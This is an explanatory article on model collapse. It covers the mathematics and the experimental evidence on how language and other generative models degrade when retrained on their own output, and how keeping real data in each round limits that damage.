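Some quantities are numbers rather than categories, such as the length of the trip in a travel problem. Suppose the lengths follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ of 300 km and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 50 km. In each round, the current model writes $n$ problems, and the next model takes its mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) from the trip lengths in them. The usual variance estimate divides by $n - 1$ instead of $n$, which makes it correct on average, so the expected variance stays at 2,500 km² in every round.

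In almost every run, though, the variance shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel out. In a simplified case, the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One gain and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. After 20 rounds, a run with ten gains and ten losses has 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% left. About one run in a million gains every time and ends with 3,325 times the original variance. Rare runs like this keep the average variance across runs at its original value.

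The factors in the bell-curve case are much closer to 1, so the collapse is slower. In a typical run, the variance falls to about $e^{-t/n}$ of its original value after $t$ rounds, which is 37% after $n$ rounds and under 1% after $5n$. Suresh and colleagues prove an upper limit on the collapse time that is also proportional to $n$.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs with 100 samples per round, starting from a variance of 1 and keeping the mean fixed. After 100 rounds, about 10% of the runs had a variance of 0.05 or less. After 500 rounds, more than 70% did, though at least one run had a variance above 10,000. They argue that collapse should be judged by what is likely in one run rather than by an average over many, since a laboratory has only one sequence of models.

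### The wandering mean

The mean also changes, because the average of $n$ sampled trips is never exactly the model's own mean. Each round adds an error that is independent of the earlier ones in direction, with an expected square of $\sigma^2/n$. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error is

$$E[(\mu_t - \mu)^2] = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 100 samples per round, each round adds 2,500 / 100 = 25 km² to the expected squared error, which corresponds to a typical step of about 5 km. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error is 2,500 km², as large as the original variance, and it keeps growing without limit.

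Shumailov and colleagues prove a general version of both results: the expected squared distance between the latest bell curve and the original goes to infinity, while the variance goes to zero with probability 1. It is easy to read this as saying that the error grows because the tails disappear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that the cause is different. For two bell curves, the squared distance has two parts:

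$$(\mu_t - \mu)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma)^2$$

Only the part of the error for the mean grows without limit. The part for the spread equals $\sigma^2$ once $\sigma_t$ has reached zero. (Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly write that this part goes to zero, but it is bounded either way.) The tails do vanish, but the error diverges because the mean wanders away from the true value. Diverging error and disappearing tails are two of the eight definitions of model collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the research literature, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

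The infinite error is also an average over all possible runs. Suresh and colleagues point out that the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, so in every run it settles at a finite value. In a typical run of the trip example, the mean settles within roughly 50 km of the original 300 km, and the model then writes only trips of that final mean length. In rare runs the variance grows and the mean takes enormous steps, which pushes the average error up indefinitely.

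Using more samples slows both effects, but preventing them requires more samples each round. For the mean of a bell curve with a fixed spread, Xu and colleagues show that the total error stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the round number. If round $t$ uses $t$ times the original number of samples, the errors add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. With $t^2$ times as many, they add up to about 1.6 times the error from the first real dataset, but round 100 then needs 10,000 times the original number of samples.

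The requirement is stricter if the estimates are biased, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. In one example from Xu and colleagues, each estimate had a bias about as large as its random error, and even $t^2$ growth was too slow.

### A low temperature is much faster

Developers introduce a bias themselves when they sample at a temperature other than 1. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

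$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For two items, this raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5, each round squares the odds. An 80/20 split has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1 after one round (94.1/5.9) and 256 to 1 after two (99.6/0.4). The table shows the share of the more common item, starting from 80% and assuming unlimited samples:

| Temperature | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
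|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 58.6% | 50.0% |

Larger samples reduce changes due to chance, but not the shift caused by sampling at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, chance typically moves an 80% share by about 1.3 percentage points in one round with 1,000 samples, and by 0.04 points with a million. A temperature of 0.5 raises it by 14.1 points regardless of the sample size.

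The loss is greatest for rare items. In the four-word example, one round at a temperature of 0.5 cut the word "that" from about 800 appearances in 10,000 continuations to about 200. A second round would leave about 8.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop that keeps adding generated samples to the original dataset instead of replacing it. At sampling temperatures below 1, the model typically ends up producing only a few outputs. Above 1, the remaining outputs become equally likely, so the model no longer distinguishes common items from rare ones. Even a slight departure from 1 eventually has one of these effects. At exactly 1, the distribution changes only at random.

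For a developer who plans several rounds, these results favour sampling at a temperature of 1 and using a verifier, rather than a lower temperature, to remove the extra mistakes.

### What the simple models leave out

Real networks generalise beyond the frequencies in their training data, so they may give some probability to items they have never seen. Gilestro repeatedly retrained several small networks on their own output and compared them with the drift model. Two networks that generated sequences spread probability onto unseen items, which slowed their collapse but also allowed false variants to persist. An image network concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. Gilestro reproduced both patterns by adding a single setting to the drift model, either a small chance of producing items at random or a temperature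 below 1.

Language models vary in a similar way. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the drift model on three kinds of them, starting with simple models that predict a word from the two before it. Le trained these on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin or Melville, then retrained them on their own output for 12 rounds. About four in five rare words disappeared. Without any settings adjusted to fit the results, the drift model predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 0.03 in every round.

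A small neural network that wrote one character at a time did much worse, keeping only 4% of its rare words after six rounds, because it misspelled most of them in the first. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept 59% after ten rounds, more than the predicted 33%. Le suggests this is likely because each round restarted from the original pretrained weights, which still contained knowledge of rare words. The simple models lack this knowledge, so they exaggerate the loss for developers who fine-tune the same base model each time.

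A model can lose sequences of words before it loses the individual words. In Riis's simulations with models of this simple kind, some rare three-word sequences vanished between rounds. The model then had to predict from a shorter context, so its text remained fluent but became more generic. Counting the surviving words would not detect this loss.

Prompts can also bring information back into the loop. The derivations assume that each model writes without a prompt, but Shumailov and colleagues had their language models continue passages of real text in every round. Adding real data to the training set has a stronger effect, and several proofs show that it can stabilise the loop.

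The simple models also keep every sample, while developers filter theirs. A biased filter acts like a low temperature. For example, the judge that passed long answers twice as often as short ones raised the share of long answers from half to two-thirds. A second round would raise it to 80% and a third to 89%. In Riis's model, however, selection that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can indefinitely preserve structure that a simple next-word predictor can't reproduce, while selection that merely reflects what is already common removes it.

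## What happened when language models were retrained on their own output

The mathematics of resampling shows that repeated retraining eventually loses information, but it doesn't show how quickly a real language model degrades or which abilities decline first. To find out, researchers have repeatedly retrained language models on their own output. Whether they report "model collapse" depends partly on how they define the term.

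### Eight definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse, in three families, across 28 papers. Many of the papers never stated a definition, and some switched between several. The last column of the table shows what each kind of collapse would look like in a model that writes travel problems.

| Family | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising loss on real text | The loss rises catastrophically | Perplexity on human-written problems jumps from 20 to 200 |
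| | The loss rises at all | Perplexity goes from 20 to 21 |
| | The loss grows without limit over the rounds | Perplexity goes 20, 30, 45, 68 and so on |
| Deformed distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero | Every trip is 300 km by car |
| | Whole categories vanish or blend | Trains stop for petrol |
| | The tail disappears | Cable cars vanish, while cars and trains remain |
| | The model produces content unlike anything in the real data | Problems turn into lists of invented towns |
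| Changed scaling | More training data no longer helps as much as real data would | Doubling the dataset barely lowers the loss |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse because they define the term differently. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

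### The *Nature* experiment

In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known test on a language model. They used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, using beam search with a width of five. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The process ran for nine rounds, always starting from the real blocks, and they ran each experiment five times. They chose the model that did best on real validation text as the base for later rounds, and without this selection the models might have degraded more.

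In the first setting, the models trained for five passes over the data, with no original text kept after the start, and perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. In the second, they trained for ten passes, with a random 10% of the original data added in each round, and performance fell only slightly. Because the number of passes also changed, the real text may not account for the whole difference.

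The paper gives two baseline perplexities, 34 and 20, without explaining the difference, so they are not interchangeable. A perplexity of 28 would make the retrained models look better than a model trained on human text with a perplexity of 34, but it is 40% worse than the baseline of 20, a rise in average loss from 3.00 to 3.33 per token.

The text deteriorated more visibly. One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model's continuation stayed with churches, though it dated an 18th-century building to the late 19th century. By round 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by round 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable the text from later rounds was. The first model assigned high probability to more and more of the text, but it also assigned very low probability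 to a growing number of passages.

Because so much of the output was repetitive, the researchers tested whether repetition caused the decline by penalising repeated words during generation. Perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original run. The penalty forced the models to choose less probable words, and the next models learned from those. Suppressing repetition therefore does not fix the decline, but the penalty itself was strong enough to damage the data, so the test provides little evidence of how much repetition contributed.

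### The critics' reading

Schaeffer and colleagues examined the 2023 version of the experiment, in which perplexity rises, falls a little and then levels off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only in the sense that later models wrote passages unlike anything in the real data, and not in the sense of growing loss, vanishing categories or a vanishing tail. It would also count under the definition that treats any rise in loss as collapse. Their conclusion about the tail is open to doubt, because models that increasingly write what the first model found probable presumably write rare material less often, and average perplexity is a poor test for that.

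Their other objection is that the setting does not resemble how developers pretrain large models. Developers add new synthetic text to the existing human and synthetic text, rather than training each model only on the previous one's output. They also use more data each time and filter it better. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained this way to lose some rare material, but not to become useless.

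This objection applies to forecasts about the web, but less to a developer who fine-tunes a model on its own answers for several rounds, because that procedure often replaces the old data.

Another weakness of the *Nature* experiment is its use of beam search, which discards rare continuations in every round. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six ways of choosing words in a similar loop. Greedy decoding and five-way beam search caused the most severe degradation, which then levelled off, much as in the *Nature* experiment. With random sampling, quality declined more steadily, but the diversity of both models' text still fell by 70% at a temperature of 0.9.

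### Facts disappear while the answers stay fluent

Perplexity may not reveal a loss of factual knowledge. Keisha, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025) with Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model that can already follow instructions. They cut wikitext2 into 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens. In each round, the previous model wrote continuations for some of the blocks, and the next model trained on a mixture that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. Training lasted half a pass over the data so that changes would appear gradually. The researchers then asked 100 MMLU questions in each of five subjects covering history, geography, religion and general knowledge.

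The model reportedly went through three stages. At first it answered correctly. Later it gave wrong answers in the right form and with high confidence, and finally it stopped producing usable answers. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the second stage began only in the later rounds. When all of it was synthetic, the second stage began early and the third followed.

One question asked why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the run with 25% synthetic text, the model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, in round 4. In round 6 it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 by round 10. A user could not tell from the style or confidence of that answer that it was wrong. The example is flawed, though, because the run with 100% synthetic text begins with the wrong answer at round 0, where all three runs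 should have the same unmodified model.

The format of the question changed how soon the decline became visible. On American history questions, with 50% synthetic text in the training data, average accuracy over ten rounds was 72% when the prompt asked for a short answer, 58% for plain multiple choice, and 41% when three worked examples came first, compared with 25% for guessing. Testing with a single prompt format can therefore give a misleading picture of how much a model has degraded.

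The subject of the training text also mattered. When the researchers selected Wikipedia passages about religion, accuracy on the religion questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 points for general passages. Over 15 rounds, that is a loss of about 1 point instead of 13. They tested only one subject, and one would expect text chosen to resemble the test to protect the test score. The result is not evidence that the model kept its other knowledge.

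### Code models lost most of their ability in five rounds

Code allows a stricter measure than perplexity, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps on 5,000 of those programs.

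They also compared ways of choosing the 5,000. An external filter kept programs that compiled, or that were long enough and not too repetitive. A self-review filter had the model score its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter. For each model, the table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, using the best external filter and the best self-review filter.

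| Model | Before | After 5 rounds, no filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model lost more than a third of its score, whatever the filter. Qwen2.5-Coder started as the best of the four and lost the most without a filter. In round 5, 89.8% of the Qwen programs that the compile filter accepted ran, compared with 33.4% without the filter, but a program can run and still solve the wrong problem.

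Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. Their theory supports this, since a model that approves everything it tends to write filters out nothing. In the clearest case, self-review scores also rose while correctness fell. The table supports the conclusion less well, because self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second programming test, however, it did worse than no filter for StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama. Neither kind of filter checked whether the programs gave correct results, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filter with real tests would have worked.

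The training recipe may have made the decline steeper, because with 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs, the model trains on some programs more than once at any batch size of two or more.

### Social bias grew before general ability fell

A model can also exaggerate associations that are already in its data. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In one version of the retraining loop, the model received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9. They trained on these completed biographies and repeated the process five times.

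To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions for each biography in a held-out set. The bias gap is the difference between how often it chose correctly for men and for women, so a smaller gap means a fairer model. They ran the retraining loop both by carrying the weights over from round to round and by starting each round from the same weights.

| | Bias gap | MMLU score | Perplexity on its own training text |
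|---|---|---|---|
| After human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 | 16.1 |
| After 5 rounds, weights carried over | 19.4 | 32.1 | 10.6 |
| After 5 rounds, same starting weights | 17.9 | 39.1 | 15.6 |

After the first round with weights carried over, the gap had already grown to 15.8, while the MMLU score had barely changed, at 42.0. Biographies of nurses became easier to recognise when they were about women, and biographies of professors when they were about men.

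The researchers computed perplexity on each round's own training data, so the fall in perplexity does not necessarily mean the models improved. A model's writing becomes easier to predict as it becomes more uniform, and perplexity on human biographies could have been rising at the same time.

There is some evidence that bias grew, but it is inconsistent. When the model wrote biographies from three human examples instead of an opening, the gap rose to 18.8 in round 2 and then fell to 13.5 by round 5, probably in part because the model was getting worse at the task for everyone. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a similar one, the preference for the stereotype rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round and dropped to 55.6% after five. Training on the human biographies had already raised the main gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so some of the increase came before the synthetic text.

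### Degradation that ordinary loss curves miss

Even perplexity on human text can improve while a model is losing variety. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) also tracked the entropy of the model's next-word predictions on a fixed set of prompts, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. The table shows results for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) retrained on wikitext2. One run used only synthetic text after the start, and the other included 10% real text.

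| Round | Entropy, synthetic only | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the synthetic-only run, perplexity was still better in round 3 than at the start, although entropy had fallen by 39%. A developer watching only perplexity would have continued to round 4, when perplexity doubled.

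Zhang's formal test is less convincing. It records a warning when entropy falls below half its original value and a collapse when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value. In five runs of a small model on TinyStories, the warning came a median of two rounds before the collapse. But a fivefold rise is a very late sign of collapse. In the GPT-2 run, perplexity had already doubled by round 4, when entropy fell below half its original value. The test can also give false alarms. In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below half in round 2, but perplexity never went above 34. Falling entropy is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a model is about to fail.

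A brief repair worked less well after more rounds of retraining. Zhang briefly trained models from rounds 2 and 8 of one TinyStories run with 0.5% real text, after which their perplexities were 64 and 124, respectively. Longer training with 10% real text lowered these to 41 and 39, so the damage was still reversible.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in a model. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

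The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, and the researchers traced this to two ordinary settings. In theory, training a model on exact samples of its own output should not change it on average. But they had trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. They had also used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words that together cover 95% of the probability. When one word has at least 95%, the model always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps at first and at 90% after five rounds, so the setting removed more variety as the model became more certain.

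When the model trained on each answer once and sampled from the full distribution, the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4. This result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the theory, and neither change requires extra compute.

### Reusing the same random numbers

A hidden setting in the sampling software can cause much faster damage. Programs that generate text use a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws, to make results reproducible. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random draws when the batch has a single seed.

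At each step, vLLM draws a random number $x$ for every word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the largest ratio of probability to $x$. The chance that a word with probability $p$ wins, given its own draw, is

$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Averaged over all possible draws, this equals $p$, so a single text is a fair sample. But all the texts share one draw. Suppose "ferry" has a probability of 0.1 of being the tenth word in each travel problem, and its draw at that position is 0.05. It then appears there in about $e^{-0.45}$ = 64% of the problems instead of 10%.

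If training moves the model halfway towards that share, the probability of "ferry" rises to 0.37. In the next round, the word would appear in 37% of problems on average if the random draws are new, but in 92% if the seed is the same, because the same favorable random draw is repeated.

Liu and Han tested this with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. The table shows this share for two of the models after three rounds, under four ways of setting the seed. Both models started at 0.98 or higher.

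| Same draws for every text in a batch | Same draws in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rapid loss occurs only when both conditions are present. Seven of the eight models then fell to between 0.045 and 0.38, and in several of them a single phrase ended up in nearly every text. The damage was also in the weights, since the phrase still appeared in 46% of the damaged StableLM-2-1.6B's output when Liu and Han gave each text a separate seed. At a temperature of 0.7, the two StableLM models showed no such loss.

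Liu and Han found the same mistake, a shared seed, in the code of a published 2025 study of model collapse by Kazdan, Schaeffer and others, which retrained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In the data released for one round, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim that this changes the study's conclusions, and they did not check other papers. A shared seed cannot explain the *Nature* result, because standard beam search uses no random draws.

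Giving each text its own seed did not prevent the models from degrading. Five of the eight drifted, and their perplexity rose by about 33% to 100% in three rounds. The other three became incoherent, and one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced loops of brackets and punctuation by round 3. The measure of unique sequences stayed high for these three because their nonsensical outputs all differed from one another.

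### How far the experiments generalise

Almost all of these models and their datasets are tiny compared with current ones. Wikitext2 has about 2.1 million tokens, while Llama 3 trained on roughly seven million times as many. Studies keep reusing the same small setup. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) used OPT-125m, GPT-2, wikitext2 and five-way beam search, and its larger model had only 350 million parameters.

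Within the range of sizes tested, a model's size alone does not predict how much of its performance it keeps. Without a filter, Code Llama with 7 billion parameters kept 47% of its HumanEval+ score and SantaCoder with 1.1 billion kept 43%, but Qwen2.5-Coder, slightly larger than SantaCoder, kept only 12%. These results give no basis for assuming that a frontier model would be immune or that it would degrade in the same way.

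The training procedure seems to matter at least as much as the model. OPT-125m and GPT-2 are almost the same size, and both were trained on wikitext2 with no real text in later rounds. One model's perplexity levelled off at no more than 50% above its starting value, while the other's rose almost sevenfold. Developers can change several of the causes of degradation that researchers have isolated, such as beam search, repeated passes over the same samples, top-p sampling and shared seeds. Restarting from the original weights is less certain to help. It slowed the decline in MMLU score in the biography experiment, but made little difference to StableLM-2-1.6B in Liu and Han's tests.

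Three to fifteen rounds of retraining are enough to show early damage but too few to test long-run predictions, and results from the first rounds can be misleading. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, the degree to which the meaning of a phrase follows systematically from its parts, first rose and then fell. GPT-2's perplexity also improved for two rounds before it deteriorated. A developer who stops testing after a successful second round could therefore miss the decline, and should test every later round against the same human-written text and factual questions.

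## Keeping human and earlier data in each round

Most of the experiments in which language models lost their abilities trained each model only on the newest synthetic data. A developer can also keep the older data, and researchers compare three ways to build the training set for each round:

- **Replace** uses only the newest synthetic data.
- **Accumulate** uses the original real data and all the synthetic data so far.
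- **Fixed budget** uses a random sample of constant size from all the data so far.

Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 real travel problems, and each model then writes 10,000 more. The tenth model's training set looks like this:

| Regime | Problems in the training set | Real problems | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Accumulate | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Fixed budget | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 10% |

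Under the last two regimes, the share of real data falls towards zero as the rounds continue, but only accumulation keeps every real problem in every training set. If one of the original problems involves a cable car, replacement has an 84% chance of losing cable cars within ten rounds. Under accumulation, cable-car problems still make up 1 in 100,000 of the tenth training set, even if no model ever writes another. Under a fixed budget, the original problem has a one-in-ten chance of being in the tenth training set.

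### Small models retrained on children's stories

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, used TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens, to compare the effects of replacing earlier data in each round and of accumulating it. They trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. In each round, the latest model wrote a dataset as large as TinyStories. A new model, starting from random weights, then made one pass over either that dataset alone or all the data so far. The table shows the loss on held-out stories from TinyStories.

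| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million, 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million, 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

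Every model got worse when new data replaced the old, but slightly better when the data accumulated. At a temperature of 1.0, ten rounds of replacement raised the small model's perplexity from about 6 to 18. At 0.3 it rose to about 19,000, because low-temperature text leaves out the less likely words. With accumulation, the temperature hardly mattered over four rounds, since the original stories still contained those words.

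An accumulated dataset is also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the data each round but had the latest model write as much text as the accumulated set contained. The 9-million-parameter model's loss in round 4 was 2.18 in this control, compared with 2.39 for ordinary replacement and 1.74 for accumulation. The extra data therefore accounted for only about a third of the difference between replacement and accumulation.

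The small improvements under accumulation are weaker evidence that the synthetic stories were useful, because the fourth model also trained for four times as many steps. Another run suggests that the extra training matters more. With a fifth of TinyStories, the loss was 2.56 after one pass over the original stories and 1.99 after three. The fourth accumulated model, which made one pass each over the original stories and three synthetic sets, took more steps than the three-pass run and reached only 2.28.

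The "real" data in this experiment is TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in a deliberately simple vocabulary. It is real only in that it came from outside the loop. The experiment shows that small models can preserve a narrow, model-written distribution, which is easier than preserving the rare names and facts in human text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that the loss stayed nearly constant when they accumulated data for a model that generates molecular structures. The error of an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, so a model can lose rare features even when its error stays bounded.

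### Why the error levels off

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and others. Suppose a model predicts the duration of a trip as a weighted sum of $d$ features, such as distance and number of stops. The recorded durations include random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting the weights to $T$ real trips gives an expected squared error of

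$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

With 10 features, 111 trips and a noise variance of 1, this is 10 / 100 = 0.1. In each later round, the latest model generates new durations for the same trips, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the developer refits the weights.

Under replacement, the new weights equal the old weights plus a fresh error, so each round adds another $E_1$. Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of $n$ equal batches in round $n$. The earlier $n-1$ batches together give the old weights $w_{n-1}$, and the new batch alone would give $w_{n-1}$ plus a fresh error $e_n$. The fit to all of them is the average:

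$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,w_{n-1} + (w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The fresh error shrinks by a factor of $n$, so its square shrinks by $n^2$. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. With an all-synthetic set that grows to match the accumulated one, the total error falls in between, because $n$ times as much data divides the squared error by $n$, as with the wandering mean. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first round's.

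| Regime | Error added in round $i$ | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with a growing synthetic set | $1/i$ | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulate | $1/i^2$ | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Under accumulation, the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a much wider group of statistical models, provided the number of rounds is fixed and each round has very many samples.

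The same number appears for the bell curve of trip lengths (standard deviation 50 km, 100 samples per round). *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) derives that, under accumulation, the long-run expected variance is 98.4% of the original and the expected squared error of the mean is 41 km², a typical error of about 6 km. Under replacement, the variance almost always goes to zero.

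The argument depends on the noise being new and unbiased in every round. If a model errs in the same direction each time, that error doesn't shrink this way.

### Training on a fixed budget

Accumulation takes more compute every round because each model trains on a larger dataset than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested training with a fixed compute budget per round. Their experiments covered fitting bell curves, estimating distributions by another method, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories, and instruction tuning of Google's Gemma 2 models.

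In all five settings, the loss on real data was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually rose slowly and then levelled off, whereas under replacement it typically kept rising. This is milder than collapse, but the model still ends up permanently worse than one trained on all the accumulated data.

Some of the damage under replacement in the Gemma 2 results may come from a shared random seed that Liu and Han found in this study's code. The other four settings support the same ranking of the three regimes.

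A fixed budget reduces both the number of real items and their share, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested which matters more. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of real and synthetic conversations, and both the number and the share had a significant effect. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, synthetic ones almost always raised it. Some sets of only real examples beat mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

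This result comes from a single round of fine-tuning on unfiltered text, so it doesn't establish the best share for other cases. It does suggest that, in the fixed-budget regime, a developer who records which items are real could give them a fixed share of every training set instead of sampling the pool evenly. In the tenth round of the travel example, a 50% share would put 5,000 of the original problems in the training set, instead of about 1,000.

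### Why other studies reach harsher conclusions

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that as little as 1% synthetic data in a training set can cause collapse. They define collapse as a change in scaling, where a larger dataset no longer improves the model beyond some point. This is one of eight definitions in use.

They also study regression, but with a different kind of synthetic data. Their synthetic examples follow a different set of weights from the real ones, and the difference stays the same however much data the developer collects. If a share $p$ of the data is synthetic, the fitted weights end up a fraction $p$ of the way from the right answer to the wrong one. With unlimited data, the remaining squared error is approximately

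$$p^2 \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the squared error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone.

The height of this floor depends on the share of synthetic data. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, the noise variance is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1. The ordinary error from having $n$ examples is about $1{,}000/n$. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.00001, and the ordinary error stays above it until the dataset reaches 100 million examples. With 30% synthetic data, the floor is 0.009, and the ordinary error falls to that level at about 110,000 examples. A small share of biased data therefore does little harm to a small project, but eventually limits one that keeps growing its dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues add that giving synthetic data a lower weight does not remove the floor unless the weight falls towards zero.

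Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Dohmatob and others on synthetic text that lacks part of the tail of the real data distribution. No amount of such text alone can restore the rate of improvement that real data gives, but enough real data can overcome the problem.

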